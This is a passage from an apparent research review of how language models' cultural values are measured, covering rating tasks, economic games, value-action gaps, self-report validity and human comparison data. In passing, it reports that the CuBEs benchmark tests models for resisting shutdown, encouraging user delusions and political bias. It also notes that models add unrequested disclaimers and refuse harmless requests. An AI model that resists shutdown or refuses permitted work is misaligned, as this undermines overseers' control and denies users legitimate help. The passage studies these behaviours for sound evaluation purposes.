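Dilemmas state the conflict between two values openly, but Khan and colleagues hid it in the rating of cover letters, a task that employers increasingly give to language models. They had GPT-4o rewrite each letter, all for technology jobs, towards both poles of one of Hofstede's dimensions, for example in an individualist and a collectivist tone, while keeping the content and length. They used 100 letters for each of the six dimensions, which gave 600 pairs. The five models from their survey experiments, including GPT-4o itself, then rated the letters.

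Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task. The model acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The rating scale had four, five or six points. The model rated two letters against each other or one at a time, with or without giving reasons first. The table shows how much each change shifted the ratings. An asterisk marks shifts that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

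| Dimension | Role | Scale length | Together or separately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.293* | 0.069* | 0.043 | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.064 | 0.088* | 0.168* | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.367* | 0.067* | 0.053 | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.088 | 0.031 | 0.076* | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.106 | 0.046* | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.338* | 0.043* | 0.102* | 0.298 |

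For the last two columns, Khan and colleagues multiplied each condition's average rating by that condition's share of all the ratings, and then subtracted one product from the other. The 0.770 for long-term orientation therefore doesn't mean that the ratings moved across three quarters of the scale. Suppose 90% of the ratings come without reasons and 10% with them, and both sets average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives 0.54 − 0.06 = 0.48, although the averages are the same. If the two sets are equally large, it gives half the true difference. The significance tests kept the sizes of the sets fixed, so they are still good evidence that asking for reasons changed the ratings on three dimensions, but the size of the change is unclear.

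Some of the shifts may be reasonable. Khan and colleagues chose the three roles because they shouldn't lead to different views of a letter, but an employer may welcome caution in an applicant when a career coach would advise boldness. The effect of scale length has no similar justification, and it was small but statistically significant on five of the six dimensions. Hiding the values inside a realistic task did not remove the effects of format, partly because the model still had to answer on a rating scale.

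The hiring task also lacks ratings from human recruiters, so the results can't show whether a model hires more like a German or a Japanese manager. Rewriting a letter can also change its quality. A letter that makes the applicant sound uninterested in the long term may be a weaker application, and a model may rate it lower for that reason.

### Games with payoffs

Economic games use amounts of money instead of ratings. In the trust game, a sender and a receiver start with $10 each. The sender may pass any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much to give back. If the sender passes $6, the receiver gets $18. If the receiver then returns $9, the sender finishes with 4 + 9 = $13 and the receiver with 10 + 18 − 9 = $19, so both gain. But the receiver doesn't have to return anything, and a sender who expects nothing back will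 keep the $10. Economists therefore treat the amount sent, typically about half, as a measure of trust.

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds of a trust game as the sender against a program that always returned the same share. Each model was told to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. Against a program that returned nothing, OpenAI's o3-mini kept its full $100 when told to maximise profit, but sent everything in every round and finished with nothing when told to seek risk. Its behaviour in either run therefore mostly reflected the instruction, and would be a poor measure of its "level of trust". These are older models, but the problem is general.

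In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money would accept $1 out of $100, so people who turn down low offers show that they will give up money to punish unfairness. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on this game and several others, 100 times each. GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 every time. In the dictator game, where the other player has no say, it gave away exactly half every time.

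The two results are hard to reconcile if a game measures a single value called fairness. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) also found that most models split money equally in games like the dictator game, and estimated that the models' aversion to inequality is stronger than is usual in people. Someone with a strong aversion to inequality would reject an offer of $1. GPT-4o may be generous when it gives and undemanding when it receives, which would suit an assistant, or it may recognise the textbook answer to each game, and its choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Cook and colleagues also changed the models' choices by rewording the prompt to hide the social setting.

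The answer format affects games as well. Wang and colleagues first let the models name any amount, then repeated the games and had them choose from a list of 21 amounts. This significantly changed the decisions in 11 of 20 combinations of model and game role. The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. The standard deviation was 23% of the available range for people, 5% for GPT-4o and 3% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that vary this little can match a population's average choice but not how much its members' choices differ.

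### Simulating players from many societies

Several studies ask models to choose as members of particular societies would, then compare the choices with those of real people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) used data on how people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing chose between lotteries. Both models it tested avoided risk more than the people did. For the two Chinese cities, the models' choices were further from the human data when the prompts were in Chinese.

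*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) simulated six small societies of foragers, farmers and herders. For each society, a program collected web pages and a model condensed them into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played the games 100 times as a member of that society. The simulated Machiguenga of Peru and Tsimané of Bolivia, who cooperate mainly within families, kept more for themselves than the simulated Aché of Paraguay, who share what they hunt.

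The researchers describe the resemblance to human results as qualitative, and they had human ultimatum results for only five of the societies and dictator results for only three. The profiles also make the task easier, because a model that reads that a people shares its food equally can share money equally by following that description. Some of the web pages may even have reported how these societies played the games.

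The largest comparison is less encouraging. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* had eight models take the Global Preference Survey in place of about 70,000 of its participants from 74 countries. The survey measures six preferences: willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfairness. The models received each person's age, sex, location and self-rated cognitive ability, and answered in the local language.

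The models reproduced individual differences modestly and country differences poorly. They got the direction of the difference right in about 78% of comparisons between groups such as men and women or old and young, but in only 58% of comparisons between groups of countries that differ on a cultural dimension, such as Hofstede's individualism. Guessing would give 50%. The models seem to reproduce differences found almost everywhere, such as young men taking more risks, much better than differences between countries such as Ghana and Finland. They were closer to people in richer countries, and a country's population size made little difference.

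Averages can therefore mislead here in the opposite way from how they usually do in this research. A researcher who pooled all the individuals would find a positive correlation with human answers and might conclude that the models capture culture, even though most of the agreement comes from age, sex and ability.

### Conversations and simulated tools

Each decision so far fits in one or a few lines, but in *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) the situation develops over several turns. *CuBEs* tested 13 models for six kinds of problem behaviour, including resisting shutdown, encouraging a user's delusions, taking political sides and stereotyping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, which involved work, health or family life in one of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan, Germany and the United States. Gemini 3 Flash played the user or supplied the results of the tools that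 the tested model tried to use, then scored the transcript from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10.

*CuBEs* measures whether a model's conduct changes with the user's country. It doesn't measure how closely the model matches a population, because no people did the tasks. The clearest change was in political bias, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 with no country specified and averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. Ayad and colleagues explain that the scenarios without a country were about American partisan disputes, while the others brought in religion and colonial history. The country therefore changed the topic as well as the user, so a model might handle the same dispute identically with an Egyptian and an American and still get very different scores.

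The evidence is weaker for most behaviours. The gap between having no country and having one is statistically distinguishable from zero in 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and chance would produce about four. Five of the 14 concern political bias.

The differences between individual countries are even less certain, because each average comes from nine conversations. Kimi K2 varied most, with an average gap of 4.56 points between its highest and lowest-scoring conditions. The 95% confidence intervals for its results are about four points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1. With that standard error, the highest and lowest of 13 averages would differ by about 3.3 points by chance alone.

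Ayad and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 60 people, five from each country. Each person read 31 short passages adapted to their country and decided whether the AI in them showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. The judge gave the same label as the majority in 67.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. The people agreed much less with one another. Their kappa within countries averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a judge can agree with the majority more than individuals agree with each other. But when five people from one country disagree this much, their majority label is an unreliable standard for checking the judge.

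The majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria judged stereotyping more strictly than those elsewhere. Ayad and colleagues take such differences as evidence that people from different cultures have different thresholds for what counts as stereotyping. That may be true, but each country's annotators read their own versions of the passages, and some versions may have contained cruder stereotypes than others. Giving every group the same passages, as well as the local ones, would separate the two explanations.

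The human check also covered only short passages with three labels, whereas the main results are ten-point scores for whole conversations. Gemini 3 Flash both played the users and judged the outcomes, so an oddity in how it interprets a situation could affect both. All the conversations were in English.

### Hypothetical choices and self-report

A critic could say that dilemmas and games only collect another kind of self-report, about what a model would do instead of what it values, because opposing an imaginary holiday policy has no consequences for the model.

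Economists face the same objection with people. They can answer it by paying participants according to their choices or by checking that unpaid answers predict real behaviour. The Global Preference Survey relies on such checks. Falk, Becker and colleagues chose its questions through an experimental validation procedure, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, Becker, Dohmen and colleagues found that people's answers to the survey are related to how much they save, how long they stay in school and how they treat others. These checks support the use of hypothetical questions with people but, as with value surveys, they don't carry over to models.

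Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can't pay a model and can only tell it to imagine being paid. They conjecture that this matters little, because payment is meant to discourage untruthful answers and models may have no interests of their own to protect. In their tests of how consistently models allocate a budget, leaving out the imaginary payment made no substantial difference. But even a model with no intent to mislead could answer a dilemma one way and act differently when handling email, because its training shaped the two kinds of output separately.

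The objection that behaviour in a test may not represent real conduct applies more to some tests than to others. A laboratory task always differs from ordinary life, and the people taking part know this. A language model has only the text and other data it receives. If a simulated inbox supplies exactly what a real one would, the model can't tell them apart, so its action in the test is as good a sample of its conduct as an action in real use. This argument fails if the simulation contains clues that it is a test, such as a user who writes like a language model or a company with no history.

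By this standard, the consequences in the table's last column matter less than how closely the task resembles one that people give to models. Nothing depends on the rating in Khan and colleagues' hiring task, but a recruiter could send a model almost the same prompt. The trust game has payoffs and a second player, but few users ask an assistant to play it. Researchers can accept a cover-letter rating as a small piece of real behaviour, even if its format has problems. For dilemmas and games, they have to give the same models realistic tasks as well, and show that the choices predict what the models do in them.

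## Whether the methods agree on the same models

Researchers give the same models two kinds of test to see whether the results of one carry over to the other. Many of these studies look for a value-action gap, a mismatch between the values stated and the actions chosen. The term comes from research on people, such as students who approve of recycling but don't do it.

The studies measure two kinds of agreement. Some check whether a model's stated view of a value matches its own choice when that value is at stake. Others check whether the models that score highest on a questionnaire also score highest on another measure. If every model praises honesty and acts honestly, each one is consistent, but the small differences between their questionnaire scores may still not show which is the most honest. Ranking models therefore requires the second kind of evidence.

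### Stated values and written actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models, none of them current, with a framework called ValueActionLens. It paired each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as equality, wealth and obedience, with 132 settings, one for every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each of the 7,392 pairs, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions.

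In the first task, the model had to suppose it came from the country and rate how strongly it agreed with the value in that area of life. In the second, it chose between the two actions. Both tasks collected steered answers. The researchers used eight versions of each prompt, shuffled the order of the actions, averaged the results and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

GPT-4o-mini's stated view differed from its chosen action in 1,144 of the 7,392 pairs, or 15.48%. That sounds fairly consistent, but its alignment rate was only 0.564 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures come from the same answers. The alignment rate is an F1 score, which leaves out the pairs where the model sided with the value both times:

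F1 = 2 × pairs with disagreement in both tasks ÷ (2 × pairs with disagreement in both tasks + mismatches)

The published F1 score of 0.564 and the mismatch counts are enough to reconstruct the other pairs, but only approximately, because the score is an average over the 11 topics.

| GPT-4o-mini | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | about 5,510 | 415 |
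| Disagreed with the value | 729 | about 740 |

The match rate of 84.5% looks high mainly because GPT-4o-mini favours most of the values. It chose the action for the value in about 84% of pairs, so a questionnaire filled in with "agree" every time would have matched its actions almost as often, but with an F1 score of 0. If GPT-4o-mini's answers and actions had been unrelated, its F1 score would have been about 0.17. Its actual score of 0.564 shows that they are related. Cohen's kappa is about 0.47.

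The rows of the table are more informative than these summary figures. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with a value predicted its choice of action much better than its disagreement did. It chose the matching action 93% of the time when it agreed with a value, but chose the opposing action only about half of the time when it disagreed.

The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches (14.25%) but a lower F1 score than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate (19.22%) was less than four points above GPT-4o-mini's, but its F1 score was only 0.179. By the same reconstruction, GPT-3.5 disagreed with the value in about 1,540 pairs but chose the opposing action in only about 190.

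The mismatches between stated values and actions also differed in direction from model to model. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. In most of its mismatches, GPT-4o-mini chose the action that supported a value it had not endorsed.

Some of the mismatches probably arise because the written actions don't closely match the values they represent. The questionnaire defines "social power" as control over others and dominance, which models tend to reject. For work in India, the action representing this value is making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding people to deadlines. A model can consistently reject dominance and still choose this kind of ordinary management.

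Shen, Clark and Mitra had 27 people from nine of the countries check a sample of 90 actions. The majority found that 88% of the actions accurately reflected agreement or disagreement with the value. The 12% error rate is not far below the mismatch rate, so faulty actions could explain a good part of the gap, although a faulty action won't always change the model's choice.

The choices also had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, but that study measured preferences between kinds of work, not values.

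### Lower scores for African and Asian settings

Five of the seven models had clearly lower F1 scores in the six African and Asian countries (Nigeria, Egypt, Uganda, India, Pakistan and the Philippines) than in the United States, Canada, Australia and the three European countries. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.52 in the first group and 0.61 in the second, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.38 and 0.49. The difference was small for Gemma 2 and negligible for GPT-3.5.

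Models may have a less coherent picture of these countries, so their answers and choices agree less often. But an F1 score can also fall when consistency stays the same. Each country has 616 pairs. Suppose a model has 95 mismatches for each of Canada and Nigeria, but disagrees with the value in both tasks 62 times for Canada and 42 times for Nigeria. Its F1 score is 124 ÷ 219 = 0.57 for Canada and 84 ÷ 179 = 0.47 for Nigeria. The model is equally consistent for both countries but rejects fewer values when it answers as a Nigerian. Comparing the mismatch rates country by country would distinguish between the two explanations.

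The quality of the actions may also differ between countries. Nobody from Nigeria, Pakistan or Uganda took part in the human check. Egyptian annotators accepted 7 of their 10 actions as accurate, while the German and American annotators accepted all 10 of theirs. The sample is tiny, but less accurate actions for some countries would lower the scores there.

ValueActionLens compares a model with itself, so even a sound regional difference would be a difference in self-consistency. A model that applied the same crude stereotype of Nigerians in both tasks would score high.

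### The same gap in people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the same two tests to people and to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The first test, VALACT-15K, is based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different value. The second test was a 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire.

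The researchers recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each completed the questionnaire and answered just over 100 of the scenario questions.

Every respondent had two profiles of ten numbers. The questionnaire profile showed how strongly they endorsed each value, and the scenario profile showed how often they chose it. The correlation between the two average profiles was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

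Ten values are very few points for a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, and the interval for 0.41 from about −0.30 to 0.83. The results are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one, and they give no reason to think that models are less consistent than people. The models' answers barely changed when the researchers reworded the scenario prompts or raised the sampling temperature, so random noise in those answers is not the problem. But with so few points, one or two unusual values can change the correlation a great deal.

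Within each format, the average profiles of people and models were closely correlated, at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the scenarios. Changing the format therefore altered the profile far more than replacing people with models did.

A likely reason is that some options are better advice. In one scenario, a mother learns that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to a party at his new girlfriend's house, although they had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted, suggest meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind her former partner of family traditions. Many people would recommend the meeting, whatever they value most. If the sensible option often expresses the same few values, everyone's scenario profile will look alike. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate how sensible each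 option is and comparing only options with similar ratings.

The same explanation may apply to the result Huang and colleagues emphasise most. The scenario profiles of any two models, American or Chinese, correlated at 0.99 or more. They conclude that training has made the models' values nearly uniform. However, a correlation shows only that two profiles have the same shape. If one model chose power twice as often as another but still less often than any other value, the correlation could remain very high. Negru and colleagues did find that American and Chinese models differed on debate statements, in the same direction as the two populations do.

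Individual people varied much more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this spread is noise, because each participant answered only about 43 questions involving each value, while each model answered 6,000, except Grok 4, which answered a tenth of the set. Participants who saw a scenario a second time gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. A fairer comparison would give each model the same number of questions as a person.

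Uniform models also make it impossible to check whether the two methods rank models in the same order. If the scenario profiles are almost identical, a questionnaire has hardly any differences to predict.

### Three ways of reading an answer

The gap might also depend on how researchers read the questionnaire answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues compared three ways of reading them: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model writes. They also tested which of these best predicts a model's view of concrete actions.

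Scoring the whole answer was the steadiest method on average. Using the written text was the second steadiest for the Llama and Qwen models when the researchers changed the order or labels of the options, but neither it nor the letter method was consistently better across prompt styles.

To test whether models' survey answers are related to the actions they favour, Shen, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write ten scenarios for each World Values Survey question, with two opposing actions in each. In one scenario for the question on how important family is, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. Each model rated how much it favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probabilities it had given to the corresponding survey answers.

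The correlations were weak with all three methods, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. In smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly, they were often negative or indistinguishable from zero. The highest correlations, about 0.4, came from the written answers of two mid-sized Qwen models, so the most stable method was not the best predictor. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from Kovač and colleagues, who found that models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

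These figures may understate how well a value predicts behaviour in general. Each rating concerns one action in one situation, where many other things matter. Someone who cares deeply about family may still prefer a nearby home with trained staff. Suppose that each rating correlates at 0.2 with the survey answer and at 0.2 with the ratings of the other scenarios for the same question. The average of ten ratings would then have a correlation of

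10 × 0.2 ÷ √(10 + 90 × 0.2) = 0.38

with the survey answer. A questionnaire can thus be a poor guide to a single decision but a moderate guide to a tendency.

The study is also limited because GPT-4 both supplied and filtered the scenarios, all the models were open ones that are now old, and the models rated actions rather than taking them.

### From choices to free advice

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison, found that value profiles from ratings agreed more closely with those from choices than with those from free answers. The median rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.43, respectively.

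In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) extended the earlier work on written actions to advice. They showed four models everyday dilemmas and asked whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. The models then wrote the advice, and two versions of GPT-4.1 identified which values it supported or opposed.

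Agreement was modest. The four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels and gives each label equal weight. Random labels would score about 0.30. Having the models reason through the dilemma first lowered agreement for three of them. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 0.45 to 0.42, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.48 to 0.50.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is, because a value the advice doesn't mention counts as neutral. If a model says six values deserve encouragement and then writes advice that draws on only three, the other three count as mismatches, even though the advice doesn't contradict them. Such omissions would produce the result that Rakshit and colleagues report for GPT-4o, which often endorsed benevolence and self-direction but gave advice that matched these endorsements little better than chance.

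Another of their measures gives an upper limit on the number of real contradictions. The average distance between GPT-4o's stated values and its advice was 0.17, where 1 means that every value flipped from encouraged to discouraged or the reverse. An omission counts as one step and a reversal as two, so a distance of 0.17 across ten values equals 3.4 steps. That allows at most 1.7 reversals per dilemma on average, and there were probably far fewer.

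In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' choices with their free advice, without using any self-report. They had a model write 9,261 scenarios from a guide to the customs of 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which by custom the host should set aside and open later. Three models either chose between opening it later and opening it right away, or gave advice in their own words, which two LLM judges compared with the documented custom.

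When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in multiple-choice questions more often than they recommended it in open-ended advice. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended use. But a model with no information about a custom still has a 50% chance of choosing the right option, and no such chance when it gives open-ended advice. If models pick at random whenever they lack the information, the share of questions for which they have it is 2 × accuracy − 1. The middle column of the table shows the scores after this correction.

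| Model | Chose the documented behaviour | Chose it, corrected for guessing | Recommended it in free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 87.3% | 74.6% | 74.5% |

After the correction, the average gap between the formats disappears. The correction is rough, since a model that lacks information about an Indonesian custom may choose an answer based on an American one instead of choosing at random. Equal averages also don't show that the models succeeded on the same scenarios in both formats. Still, most of the apparent gap could come from the number of options.

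The models' free-form advice and the questionnaires agree on which cultures the models favor by default. With no country named, the advice fitted the customs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points.

### Self-descriptions and human ratings

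Two studies from June 2026 examine self-report in more depth. Both measure general traits such as caution and honesty, so they provide evidence about questionnaires as a method, not about cultural alignment.

Contreras compared 25 models' descriptions of themselves with 151 people's ratings of their responses. Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests written for humans. A mismatch in those studies could mean that human traits such as extraversion don't suit language models, which might still describe themselves accurately in other terms. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The answers fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

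The questionnaire did extremely well on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and the same five groups appeared when Contreras analysed the second half of the data separately. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings of the models' behaviour at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were informative, because people and LLM judges agreed with each other at 0.51 on average.

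| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | LLM judges and human ratings | Highest correlation the human ratings allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The last column is the limit set by the reliability of the human ratings. The models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness. People distinguished between models more reliably on this trait than on any other, but the models' self-descriptions did not help tell them apart. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded than average.

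Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. This is 71% of the possible maximum, but the confidence interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a response (0.12) and was more closely related to how often a model offered further, unrequested help (0.35).

The study covers only 25 models, so the result for any one trait is uncertain. The average over five traits is less uncertain, but it is based on only 20 prompts, while a questionnaire is about behaviour in general. If the prompts gave models few reasons to refuse, for example, the responses would show little about refusals. The study is strong evidence that internal consistency doesn't make a questionnaire valid, but weaker evidence that no questionnaire could predict behaviour.

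### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked under what conditions a model's self-report predicts its behaviour. They cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, in which Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared tests of sexism, racism and morality with models' behaviour in realistic tasks and found weak to negative relationships.

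Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the questions were too broad. Personality tests ask about general traits, which rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, even in people. What people say they intend to do in a particular situation correlates with their behaviour at about 0.47. They therefore compared the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intentions. For example, a Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while the corresponding specific item asks whether it intends to turn cards over carefully in a particular card game.

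Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks. They played a card game that measures risk-taking, decided whether to go along with a majority, stated and revised their confidence in an answer, and sorted words in a test of implicit bias. The researchers varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the policy the questions asked about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. A positive correlation means, for example, that a model behaved more cautiously in the runs where it reported more cautious intentions.

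The table shows the results for the specific questions. A high figure in the last column means that the model's behaviour followed the same pattern whether or not the conversation included the questionnaire.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
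| Going along with a majority | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The first condition is that the questions concern the behaviour itself. In the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the first three tasks, within the usual range for people. Big Five scores had a correlation of no more than 0.07 with behaviour in any of these tasks.

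A second condition is that the behaviour must not depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Models that had just answered questions about a policy tended to adopt it, so answering the questionnaire produced some of the agreement it was meant to detect. When the questionnaire and the behavioural test took place in separate conversations, the correlation for going along with a majority disappeared entirely, because the models described themselves in much the same way but behaved differently. Most of the correlation for honesty about confidence remained.

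A stable link can also be negative. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias in a given run gave more stereotyped answers in that run, and this held across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative relationship from research on people, who sometimes show more bias when they try to suppress it. Someone who took a stronger stated intention to mean less bias would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Including this task lowers the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.25.

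Assigning the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in most cases, but it didn't create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lacked one. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. These personas were not national ones, but studies that steer models' answers may face the same problem. A model that answers a questionnaire consistently as a Thai respondent may not act any differently when it handles a Thai user's email.

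This study is the best argument against rejecting questionnaires altogether, because it shows that the quality of the questions matters a great deal. A cultural survey question about whether more respect for authority would be good for society is about as broad as a Big Five item. A more specific question would ask what the model would do if a manager told it to send customers an unapproved document. The researchers would then give the model that task in a new conversation. We don't yet know whether the improvement seen for traits extends to cultural values.

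The reply has limits even for traits. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across all four tasks in separate conversations. The researchers also treat the honesty result as provisional, because the two policies they used for it were not true opposites. Each correlation follows a single model across different settings, so it doesn't show that models which report more honesty than others are actually more honest. That comparison between models failed for four of the five traits in Contreras's study.

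The two studies together suggest why verbosity was the exception there. Disclaimers and offers of help can appear in almost any reply, so they depend less on the situation than most behaviour does. But stable behaviour isn't enough to make a model's self-description accurate. People could also reliably tell which models were guarded, yet the models' descriptions of their own guardedness were still inaccurate.

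The table sets the results side by side. The agreement figures use different statistics, so they are not comparable from row to row.

| Study | Methods compared | Agreement found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Clark and Mitra | Stated agreement with a value; choice between two written actions | For GPT-4o-mini, 84.5% of pairs match; F1 score of 0.564 | Some actions express the value poorly, and nobody from three of the countries checked them |
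| Huang and colleagues | Values questionnaire; choice among four actions | 0.32 for models, 0.41 for people | Only ten values, and some options may simply be better advice |
| Shen, Singh and colleagues | Survey answers read in three ways; ratings of actions | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 | Each rating concerns a single action; older open models |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Stated values; free advice | Macro-F1 of 0.40 to 0.50, against about 0.30 by chance | Values that the advice doesn't mention count as neutral |
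| Arif and colleagues | Choice between two actions; free advice | 76 to 87% chosen, 58 to 75% recommended | No self-report, and guessing raises the first figure |
| Contreras | Self-description; human ratings of responses | 0.09 on average, 0.40 for verbosity | Traits, not cultures; 25 models and 20 prompts |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Specific questions about a behaviour; the behaviour | 0.40 on three tasks in the same conversation; from −0.07 to 0.53 in separate ones | Traits, not cultures; follows each model across settings and doesn't compare models |

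## Which people the models are compared with

Each method needs its own human comparison, because researchers can only say that a model writes essays or handles an inbox like an Egyptian if Egyptians have done the same task. Surveys supply by far the most human data. The combined World Values Survey and European Values Study covers 92 countries with nationally representative samples. Apart from economic games, the other methods have little comparable data. DOVE's human essays come from four countries, and the 47 people who took the VALACT-15K test all live in the United States.

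People's survey answers are a poor guide to what they put first in a particular situation, so survey data is not a good comparison for every method, although using it throughout would save a lot of work. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026) tested this with Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. When a situation involved two of Schwartz's values, a participant's questionnaire answers matched their ranking of the two about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model translated the participants' own descriptions of their values into Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes would push the result towards 50%. Priorities also changed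 with the topic. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in matters of law and rights, and well below it in personal life choices.

### Averages and distributions

Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answer 5. The national average is 3, so a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, even though nobody in the country gave that answer.

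The table compares this model with three others. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used, reaches 1 when two distributions have no answers in common. The earth mover's distance, which works like DOVE's, is the average number of scale points that the model's answers have to move to match people's answers. Partial credit is the average over all pairs of a model's answer and a person's answer.

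| Model's answers | Difference in averages | Partial credit | Jensen-Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Each option equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 5 equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last model reproduces the country's opinions, and only the two distances distinguish it from the others. Partial credit gives all four models the same score, because an answer that earns more credit against one half of the population earns equally less against the other. Reproducing disagreement never raises this score, and in less divided populations the score is highest for a model that always gives the median person's answer.

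The two distances rank the second and third models in opposite orders. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so if the person answered 1, a model's answer of 2 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 5. It therefore suits options with no natural order, such as a list of political parties, but the earth mover's distance is better for rating scales.

### Differences within a country

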